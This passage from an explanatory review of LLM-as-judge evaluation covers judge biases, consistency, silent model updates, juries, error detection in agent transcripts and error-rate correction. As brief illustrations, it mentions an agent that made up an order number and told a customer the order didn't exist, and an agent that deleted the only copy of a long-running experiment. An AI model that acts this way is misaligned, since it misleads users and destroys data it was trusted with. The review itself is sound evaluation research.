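A judge can come to agree more with people without becoming less biased. With the combined method, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people improved the most, but its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length bias went from −0.12 to +0.14. No remedy reduced length bias for every judge.

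Some of the improvement may come from how often the judges called ties. People called 97 of the 400 comparisons a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 ties with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined method, which gave it more chances to match the ties people called. Claude Sonnet 4's count fell from 98 with the plain prompt to 50 with the combined method. With the plain prompt, it often called ties on pairs that people had not called ties.

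The order swap can also lower measured accuracy. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, it reduced accuracy for all five judges, with GPT-4o falling from 73.4% to 62.3%. Much of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which treats a verdict that changes with the order as a tie and counts it as wrong. If the verdict depends on the order for 20 pairs out of 100, a judge that sees each pair once will get about ten of them right by luck. With the swap, it gets none of them right, so accuracy falls by about ten points. The judge hasn't become worse at recognising good answers, and the swap has identified pairs that a person should review.

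Reasoning alone was the safer choice on LLMBar, where it raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% and didn't lower any other judge's. Turning every disagreement into a tie is unsuitable when a team knows one answer must be better, but it's probably useful for comparing two similar prompts.

A team with human labels can also correct a judge's confidence after it has given its verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias as a gap between the judge's confidence and people's choices within a group of comparisons. For example, in comparisons where one answer is much longer, a judge might be 80% confident in the longer one on average, while people choose it only 60% of the time. The bias for that group is 0.20, and the correction moves the judge's confidence towards 60%.

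The method makes such corrections for many groups at once, including groups nobody named in advance. Its guarantee is stronger when the team names a suspected bias, for example by marking which answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. Across five sets of human preferences, it reduced these gaps and improved the judge's predictions of people's choices. But it treats those choices as correct, so if the shop's labellers also favour bullet points, the corrected judge will keep that bias.

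## Consistency, newer judges and juries

*Test-retest reliability* measures how often a judge repeats its own verdict on the same item. A team can calculate it without human labels, but a high figure doesn't prove that the judge works, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

### Repeating a verdict and being right

Norman and colleagues ran 16 of their 21 judges three to five times on the same pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench. It also had the largest position bias of all 21 judges and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench, at 0.289. A judge can be both consistent and biased, because one that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run, regardless of the quality of the answers.

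A low consistency figure is still a useful warning, because a judge that contradicts itself on an item with one correct verdict must be wrong at least once. The 16 judges' average fell from 0.943 on MT-Bench to 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same gap between consistency and agreement with people in scores from 0 to 100. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each graded 300 answers three times, and nine people graded the same answers. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA's scores were also too high by 23 points on average.

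Noise in the human labels can't explain this, because the average correlation between pairs of the nine people was 0.967. That is far higher than in most studies of human graders, perhaps because the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and many were plainly bad. Both judges are small models from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

In Sunkavalli's essay study, one or two runs per essay were enough for a highly reproducible score, but the judges were less accurate than a second trained human rater on three of four sets of English essays.

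### What changes a verdict when the answer stays the same

One cause of inconsistent verdicts is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, while at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

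A hosted model can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on Google's cloud platform, with the temperature at 0 and the model version unchanged. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. A likely cause is that the service processes many customers' requests together, which can change the rounding in its calculations and therefore which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Ayyagari did not test this explanation.

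Gemini's verdicts flipped mostly in close cases. On the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, the flip rate was about 40%. Across a whole benchmark these changes mostly cancelled out, and the same models came top in all ten runs. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less steady and changed their top three or top five in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. For the shop, inconsistency matters most when a single verdict decides whether a customer sees an answer.

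Settling a single close case can take more runs than that. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. The 50-run verdict is the judge's most common answer, though, and it may be wrong.

The wording of a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts more than chance does. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.518 with a plain prompt, 0.627 with worked examples, and 0.725 when the prompt also told it not to overthink. That last instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge.

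Some judges are much less sensitive. *SLMJury* prompted its best small judges to act as strict, lenient or other kinds of graders, and their accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. Those judges were given the correct answer, which probably made the persona matter less.

The rating scale can also change how well a judge agrees with people. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale was best in at least one. A team therefore can't pick the right scale from general advice, but it can try two or three on its own labelled answers.

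### Replacing the judge

*Silent Updates* (2026) notes, citing several earlier studies, that a provider can change a hosted model without telling its users. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible case involving a dated version of GPT-4o, which users would expect to stay fixed. The effect under study averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers had kept the procedure and the model name the same, so they inferred a silent update. This is a single case, and they could not inspect the model.

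Providers also withdraw models. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the essay study and could not use it for the English essays.

Replacing a judge with a larger or newer model from the same series may not improve its verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, comparing each model with the next in its series on three datasets. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both were between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, where accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release differed from the next by more than 2.2 percentage points.

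The other 16 results don't prove that the newer or larger judges were no better, since small gains are hard to detect. Larger jumps between models can also bring clear progress, as they did for OpenAI's models on JudgeBench. But a team can't assume that the next release will judge the team's material better.

A new judge may also use the scale differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They measured score shifts in units of standard deviation (SD), which is based on the spread of the scores. They also measured the gap between each judge's scores for sound and flawed proposals.

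| Replacement | Change in average score | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Gap between sound and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% would happen even if the same judge ran twice, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6. The results still contradict the common belief that newer judges are always stricter. Two of the new judges were also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

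The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so choosing its "top 30%" mostly meant breaking ties. The problem didn't show in its critiques, which were specific to each proposal. When the prompt asked only for a list of defects, the judge listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the scoring prompt restored some of the spread in scores. The same model still gave useful scores on code reviews.

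If a new judge shifts all the scores by a similar amount, a team can adjust them. If it changes the order of the outputs, no adjustment will restore the old order, and the team has to grade the old outputs again with the new judge. If it gives most outputs the same score, Zhang and Yang advise against using it at all. They propose making about 200 calls on a fixed set of known items to find out which of these has happened.

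Sunkavalli found that a smaller check can catch a change in strictness. All five replacements in the essay study shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched judges between two year groups could have mistaken such a shift for a drop in the students' writing. Grading the same 20 essays with the old and new judges revealed four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. The shop could keep a similar set of labelled answers and regrade it whenever the judge changes, and every few weeks if the model is hosted.

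### What a jury adds

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, or of several runs of one judge, usually by majority vote. Suppose five judges each give the right yes/no verdict 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

So the jury is right 84% of the time. The gain disappears if the judges all make the same mistakes, because the majority verdict is then the same as any single judge's.

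Yang, Hou and Yang use a beta-binomial model for the cases in between. It gives each item its own probability q that a judge will get it right. Easy items have a q near 1, and items that mislead the judges have a q near 0. Across items, q follows a beta distribution, whose shape depends on the average accuracy p and the error correlation ρ:

s = 1/ρ − 1, α = p × s, β = (1 − p) × s

With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.429, α is 0.300 and β is 0.129. The probability that exactly k of five judges are right is

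P(k) = C(5, k) × B(k + α, 5 − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from five and B is the beta function, which spreadsheets and statistics programs can calculate. The results are:

| Judges that are right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.2% | 2.8% | 13.2% | 30.9% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 84% |
| Error correlation 0.7 | 17.7% | 6.4% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 8.4% | 56.4% | 71% |

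When the correlation between judges is 0.7, four extra judges add less than one percentage point of accuracy. Unanimous verdicts are also much less reliable. They are wrong almost a quarter of the time, compared with about 1% for five independent judges.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for repeated runs of one judge. On LLMBar, Yang, Hou and Yang measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models, even at a temperature of 0.7. The beta-binomial model typically predicted jury accuracy to within one percentage point, while assuming independence typically gave errors of eight or nine points.

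For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 46.3% with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The rise from one run to five amounts to about eight pairs out of 419, so it could be chance. Because this judge was right less than half the time, a majority vote of five independent judges with the same accuracy would do worse than one, at about 43%. The runs here were highly correlated, so the extra votes barely changed accuracy instead of lowering it.

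### Juries of different models

Using different models as judges should make their errors less alike. Verga and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2024 with a jury of three inexpensive models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They compared the jury with GPT-4 on three sets of factual questions, using kappa to measure agreement with human labels.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
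|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the jury | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Jury of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. But most of its advantage came from members that were better than GPT-4 at this task. The jury scored at most 0.014 higher than its own best member, and slightly lower on HotpotQA. It did better at ranking chatbots, where its correlation with Chatbot Arena's public ranking was 0.917, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. Its errors also varied less from one graded model to another, which matters when one of those models is related to a judge.

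Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger jury of nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

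effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391). Using models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

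The jury was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On three other datasets, the best member beat the jury by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli reconciles this with the 2024 result by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their jury with an average judge. They mainly compared it with GPT-4, which did poorly on that task, but the two studies are still consistent. In both, a jury does about as well as its best member or somewhat worse on most tasks, and better than a poorly chosen single judge. A team without human labels can't know which judge is best, so a jury is a reasonable safeguard.

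Labels can also help a team weight the judges' votes. Liu and colleagues combined six small judges with equal weights and got an average correlation of 0.304 with human scores, below the 0.341 of the best single judge for each test. A small model trained on human labels to weight the judges differently for each item reached 0.383. Its lead over the best single judge was uncertain on the original ten tests but clearer across 16. Kohli had less success with simpler weighting methods, which recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

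### Letting judges debate

In a debate, judges read one another's reasoning and can change their verdicts. According to *SLMJury*, an earlier system called ChatEval used debate to improve the grading of open-ended text. *SLMJury* tested debate on answers that are either correct or incorrect. Three small judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration. A majority vote among three judges without debate did better than the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

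Yang, Hou and Yang saw large gains when a weak judge debated a strong one. When Qwen3-1.7B was paired with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. The program recorded any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for the first answer, so some of the gain may come from correcting formatting failures. How much is unclear, because the program didn't log how often this happened. Debate also brought no advantage over using the strong judge alone. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 by itself scored 90.0%.

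### When judges agree with one another

Correlated errors also make agreement among LLM judges weak evidence that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then scored how fully each step of the analysis covered what the court had considered.

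The judges agreed with one another moderately well on this criterion, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated with the students' average scores at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The students are an unreliable standard, however. Their alpha was 0.09 on this criterion and no higher than 0.14 on the other two. Raina and colleagues attribute this to scores bunched near the top of the scale, and the students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Bunched scores still carry little information about which analysis is better. If we take 0.09 as the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not so far below that. The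 judges and the students also ranked the three prompts for GPT-5.4 in the same order.

Tiwari's study doesn't have this problem, because its human graders agreed closely. Its two judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, well above how either correlated with people's scores. If the shop's second judge confirms the first, the two may share a mistake. An employee with the returns policy can check for this by reviewing a sample of the answers on which they agree.

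## How well judges find errors in answers and agent transcripts

An assistant can go wrong in several ways, and a judge needs different material to catch each of them.

| Error | Example from the shop | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The assistant says the shoes are waterproof, but they aren't | Knowledge of the fact, or a document that states it |
| Unsupported claim | It promises a refund within three days, but the policy gives no time | The policy |
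| Broken instruction | It offers a discount, which its prompt forbids | The prompt under test |
| Wrong step by an agent | It looks up the wrong order before answering | The transcript |

An unsupported claim can still be true. The refund may well arrive in three days, but the assistant had no basis for promising it. Similarly, an agent can take a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs of agents that answer questions by searching the web. They found errors along the way in 36.9% of the runs that ended successfully.

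A judge can also detect an error without locating or explaining it. Suppose a customer gives an order number and asks for a refund. The agent looks up a made-up number instead, finds nothing, and tells the customer that the order doesn't exist. A judge that marks the whole conversation as failed has detected the error. To locate and explain it, the judge has to pick out the lookup rather than the reply, and say that the agent made up the number. A team that blames the reply may rewrite the wrong instruction and leave the lookup broken.

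### When few answers are wrong

Suppose the shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers and 3% of them are wrong. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Sound | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

Precision is 240 / 725, or 33%, so an employee who reviews the flagged answers will find about two correct ones for every wrong one. The judge flags 7.25% of the answers although only 3% are wrong, so the team has to correct the 7.25% figure before using it as an error rate.

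The first judge's raw agreement is (240 + 9,215) / 10,000, or 94.6%. A judge that passed every answer would score 97% while finding no errors. Kappa ranks the two judges correctly, at 0.44 for the first and 0 for the one that passes everything. The 0.44 is based on a chance agreement of 0.03 × 0.0725 + 0.97 × 0.9275 = 0.902.

Raising specificity to 0.99 would lift precision from 33% to 71%, while raising sensitivity to 1.00 would lift it only to 38%. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the original judge's precision would be 87%, so a team can't assume that the precision reported on a benchmark where many answers are wrong will hold for its own assistant.

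The judge is still useful at a precision of 33%. The 725 flagged answers contain 240 of the 300 errors, while 725 answers chosen at random would contain about 22.

### Judges that pass too much

A sensitivity of 0.80 is optimistic for some tasks. ReaLMistake, a 2024 benchmark by Kamoi and colleagues, tested judges on real mistakes in models' answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of the errors that judges miss in deployed agents, reports that GPT-4 and Claude caught very few of the mistakes in ReaLMistake, far fewer than people did, and that combining several runs of the same judge didn't help.

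In the same year, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) described leniency with a simple model in *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges*. It assumes that a judge gets a share P_c of the items right and calls each remaining answer "correct" with probability P₊. This gives

specificity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

sensitivity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

Llama 2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P₊ of 0.99, so it would pass almost every correct answer but catch only 66% of the wrong ones. JudgeLM-7B, a small trained judge, had a similar P_c of 0.68 but a P₊ of 0.19, so it would catch 94% of the wrong answers and pass 74% of the correct ones. Most of the judges in the study leaned towards marking answers correct.

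In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured a much stronger leaning, which they call agreeableness bias. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting it as invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

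Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If invalid feedback is the error to detect, their specificity was above 0.96 and their sensitivity below 0.25. Raw agreement can still look high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a specificity of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.25 would have a raw agreement of 90.7%, slightly worse than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything.

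Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, it would reject 40 of those and about 150 of the valid ones.

A majority vote, which accepted feedback if at least eight of the 14 judges called it valid, rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues raised this to 30.9% by rejecting any feedback that four or more judges rejected, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to choose the threshold of four. No voting rule could have caught much more of the invalid feedback without wrongly rejecting much more valid feedback, and every judge missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

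The study covers one task, and its newest judges date from 2025. Its judge prompt may also have encouraged leniency, because it presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's work and included a corrected program written by the same model as the feedback. If that model misunderstood the student's mistake, its program could make the incorrect feedback look right.

### Checking claims against evidence

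Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the source helps, but this doesn't make the judge reliable. Selene Mini, for example, misjudged more than a quarter of the answers in FinanceBench. A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on how subtle the error is.

de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, controlled this by planting the errors themselves. They took medical tasks with known answers, such as extracting the main elements of a clinical trial or working out a clinical score, and made faulty versions by adding or deleting extracts or changing the numbers. The judge had to choose the better of two versions. Their best trained judge, with 8 billion parameters, chose correctly in 90% of the pairs that differed most in quality, 83% of those in the middle and 69% of the closest ones, where guessing would score 50%. They had trained it on errors planted in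 the same way, so it may do worse on natural ones.

The shop should expect a similar pattern. Its judge can easily catch "60 days" in place of "30 days", but is more likely to miss "30 days from purchase" in place of "30 days from delivery". The shop could plant both mistakes in correct answers and check whether its judge flags each one.

Evidence is harder to check when it is spread over a long transcript. Wang and colleagues built TELBench from their research-agent runs, using 1,000 transcripts with at least one error each. They divided each transcript into about 12 stretches of work, and experts marked every stretch in which the agent relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim. Failed searches and tentative guesses didn't count as errors.

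One study compared a plain prompt with DRIFT, which checks the agent's claims one by one. DRIFT first lists the claims, noting where each one appears and where the agent starts to rely on it. It then searches the transcript for evidence and labels the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Finally, it traces which doubtful claims affected the answer.

| Judge and method | Precision, easy | Sensitivity, easy | Precision, hard | Sensitivity, hard | First error found, all |
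|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 43% | 34% | 53% | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, DRIFT | 64% | 63% | 69% | 36% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain prompt | 30% | 22% | 39% | 13% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT | 63% | 67% | 68% | 41% | 24% |

DRIFT improved both precision and sensitivity, so it didn't find more errors simply by flagging more. Running the same models inside Codex and Claude Code, two general-purpose agent tools, helped much less and sometimes made the results worse. Even with DRIFT, both judges missed more than half of the errors in the hard transcripts and rarely found the first one. Because every transcript contains an error, the test can't measure how often DRIFT would flag errors in a transcript that has none.

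### Noticing that an agent has failed

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on failed and successful runs. Its benchmark, Traverse, covers fixing software bugs, working in a computer terminal and analysing biological data. The judges had to say whether a run contained a mistake and, if so, which step contained the first one.

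The table shows results for four of the judges on the software runs, of which 306 failed and 294 succeeded. The specificity figures are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | First mistake, exact step | First mistake, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 45% | 22% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 52% | 27% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 66% | 12% | 31% |
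| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 83% | 7% | 17% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient and missed about two-thirds of the failed runs, while GPT-5.5 was too strict and flagged more than half of the successful ones. LLM judges can therefore err in either direction, and a team has to measure whether its own judge is too lenient or too strict. None of the four judges was good at telling failed runs from successful ones. Their averages of sensitivity and specificity were between 57% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%.

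On the terminal and software runs, the best judges beat a strategy of flagging every run as a failure by only two or three points of F1. The best F1 was 88% on terminal runs, against 86% for flagging everything, and 70% on software runs, against 68%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures are easier to detect in terminal runs, but flagging everything also scores higher there, because three-quarters of the terminal runs in the benchmark failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 97% of the failed terminal runs but passed only 30% of the successful ones. The judges beat flagging everything by much more on the biology runs, which are much shorter. The best F1 on those was 80%, against 54%.

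Failed runs are hard to spot partly because they often end normally. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, human annotators found nothing wrong with the last step. Some successful runs also did damage that a check of the result would miss. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### Finding the step that went wrong

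No judge found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the failed software or terminal runs. Some of the misses were runs where the judge didn't notice the failure. Counting only the failed software runs that each judge flagged, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right step 38% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 23%. A judge that names a nearby step can still help a developer, who can read the few steps around it.

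Two human annotators working separately agreed much more often on which step was the first mistake, with a kappa of 0.73. Rahman and colleagues also report that about 43% of failed runs have no single turning point because the failure builds up gradually. A judge that has to name one step will be less useful for those runs.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on a harder task, finding every error in a transcript and naming its type. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts from a web-research agent and a coding agent. The more than 20 error categories fall into three groups: reasoning errors, such as inventing a fact; planning errors, such as repeating the same tool call; and system failures, such as a timeout. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors.

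To score on joint accuracy, the main measure, a judge must identify both the step containing an error and the error's category. The best judge in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research transcripts and 5% on the coding ones. Many of the transcripts were too long for some models to read.

Newer models alone have not solved this. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 in two setups. The model was first given each whole transcript at once, then used in a system that judges every step separately and adds a few checks of the whole run.

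| GPT-5.4 as judge | Research, right step | Research, step and category | Coding, right step | Coding, step and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 29% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| Step by step | 82% | 62% | 86% | 64% |

The gain is large, but Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, the company that built the system. They define the "right step" score as the share of the judge's flags that match a labelled error. This is a form of precision, so it doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. About 29% of the steps in TRAIL contain an error, so flagging steps at random would score about 29%, the same as GPT-5.4 scored when it read whole research transcripts.

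TRAIL's labels also have faults. When an agent called a tool with invalid arguments, the annotators sometimes marked the model's step and sometimes the tool's response, so a judge could find the error and still get no credit because it marked the other one.

Judging each step alone can miss errors too, because some only show across several steps. In one research transcript, the checks of single steps found an invented answer and a badly formed tool call, but not the poor search results or the agent's repeated failed attempts. The checks of the whole run found the poor results and the repeated attempts but missed the badly formed call.

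Any score for locating errors should be compared with that of a simple guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o on TRAIL, showing it only the name, status and attributes of each step. GPT-4o never picked the exact step containing the error, while always guessing the middle step was right for 10% of the research transcripts and 3% of the coding ones. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes a trained model that found the exact step in 82% of runs on new sets of tasks. When the runs came from unfamiliar agent software, its accuracy was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% achieved by always guessing the last step.

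Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a majority vote over 40 runs of Qwen3-235B found the critical step only 29.6% of the time. Training may help more. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a judge with 4 billion parameters, on human-labelled runs and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. On 89 terminal tasks, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of about five tasks. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, and on 500 software tasks it beat Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.6 percentage points.

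### Whether the critiques are right

A judge can flag the right step for the wrong reason. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Counsel* by having people grade the judges' critiques.

Three judges read every step taken by two kinds of agent. One kind served simulated customers of an online shop who wanted to exchange items or change orders, and the other wrote code to analyse data. At each step, the judges saw the conversation up to that point but nothing later, as they would when checking a live agent. They were instructed to report any error, including unnecessary or inefficient steps.

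Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then reviewed the flagged steps in 225 transcripts, 185 from customer support and 40 from coding. With access to the whole transcript, they decided whether each flag was fully right, identified a real error but explained it badly, or should not have been raised. In one critique from the shop, the judge flagged the agent for using a placeholder order number instead of the one the customer gave.

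All three annotators labelled the first 15 transcripts, and their agreement was 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha). They divided up the rest, so most transcripts had only one annotator. A customer-support transcript took about 20 minutes to label and a coding transcript about 30.

Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest judge got the location right in about 88% of its flags and was fully right in about 65%. The paper's counts, pooled over both kinds of agent, give lower figures of 84% and 58% for GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort.

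| Judge | Flags | Fully right | Right step, poor explanation | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

About a quarter of each judge's flags pointed to a real error but explained it badly. These flags are still useful if the shop only counts errors, but an employee should check the explanations before the shop uses them to decide what to change in a prompt.

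More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B. With low effort, it flagged slightly more steps than at the higher setting, but 41% of those flags were false alarms. All three judges are open models, and only GPT-OSS-120B was directly compared at two levels of reasoning effort, so other judges may gain more or less.

In a small follow-up experiment, a judge checked each step of a customer-support agent and could ask the agent to try once more. Adding 20 fully correct critiques to the judge's prompt as examples slightly improved the agent's success rate. Adding poor critiques, or a mix of good and poor ones, made no statistically significant difference. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test, but never from the same customer's task.

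Counsel measures the judges' precision but not their sensitivity, because annotators reviewed only flagged steps. But all three judges read the same steps, so the counts set an upper limit on the weaker judges' sensitivity. GPT-OSS-120B with high effort correctly located 362 errors and Qwen3 located 216, so Qwen3 found at most 60% of the errors, even though it had the fewest false alarms. The true figure is lower if GPT-OSS-120B missed any errors, and finding those would require people to read steps that no judge flagged.

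## Estimating the true error rate from a judge's verdicts

In the 10,000-answer example, the shop's judge flagged 7.25% of the answers, but only 3% were wrong. Grading a million answers wouldn't close the gap, because the flagged share would settle closer to 7.25%.

The flagged share can also be too low. This judge misses 20% of wrong answers and flags 5% of sound ones. These mistakes cancel out only when 20% of all answers are wrong. The flagged share is too high when the true error rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

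### Working back from the flagged share

Let e be the true error rate and f the flagged share. The flags come from wrong answers that the judge catches and sound answers that it flags by mistake:

f = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the correction formula:

e = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, the formula gives (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75 = 0.03, which is the true error rate of 3%. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags wrong and correct answers at the same rate.

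Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. It works exactly if the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but a small mistake in the specificity can ruin the result:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.3% |
| 0.94 | 1.7% |
| 0.95 (true value) | 3.0% |
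| 0.96 | 4.3% |
| 0.97 | 5.5% |

If the team assumes a specificity below 0.9275, the estimated error rate is negative. Sensitivity matters much less here, because so few answers are wrong. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.70 instead of 0.80 gives an estimate of 3.5%, and assuming 0.90 gives 2.6%.

Suppose the shop has employees label 500 randomly chosen answers to measure its judge. About 485 will be sound and 15 wrong. The measured specificity then has a standard error of about one percentage point, meaning that it will typically be off by about that much by chance. As the table shows, a one-point error in specificity shifts the estimated error rate by 1.3 points.

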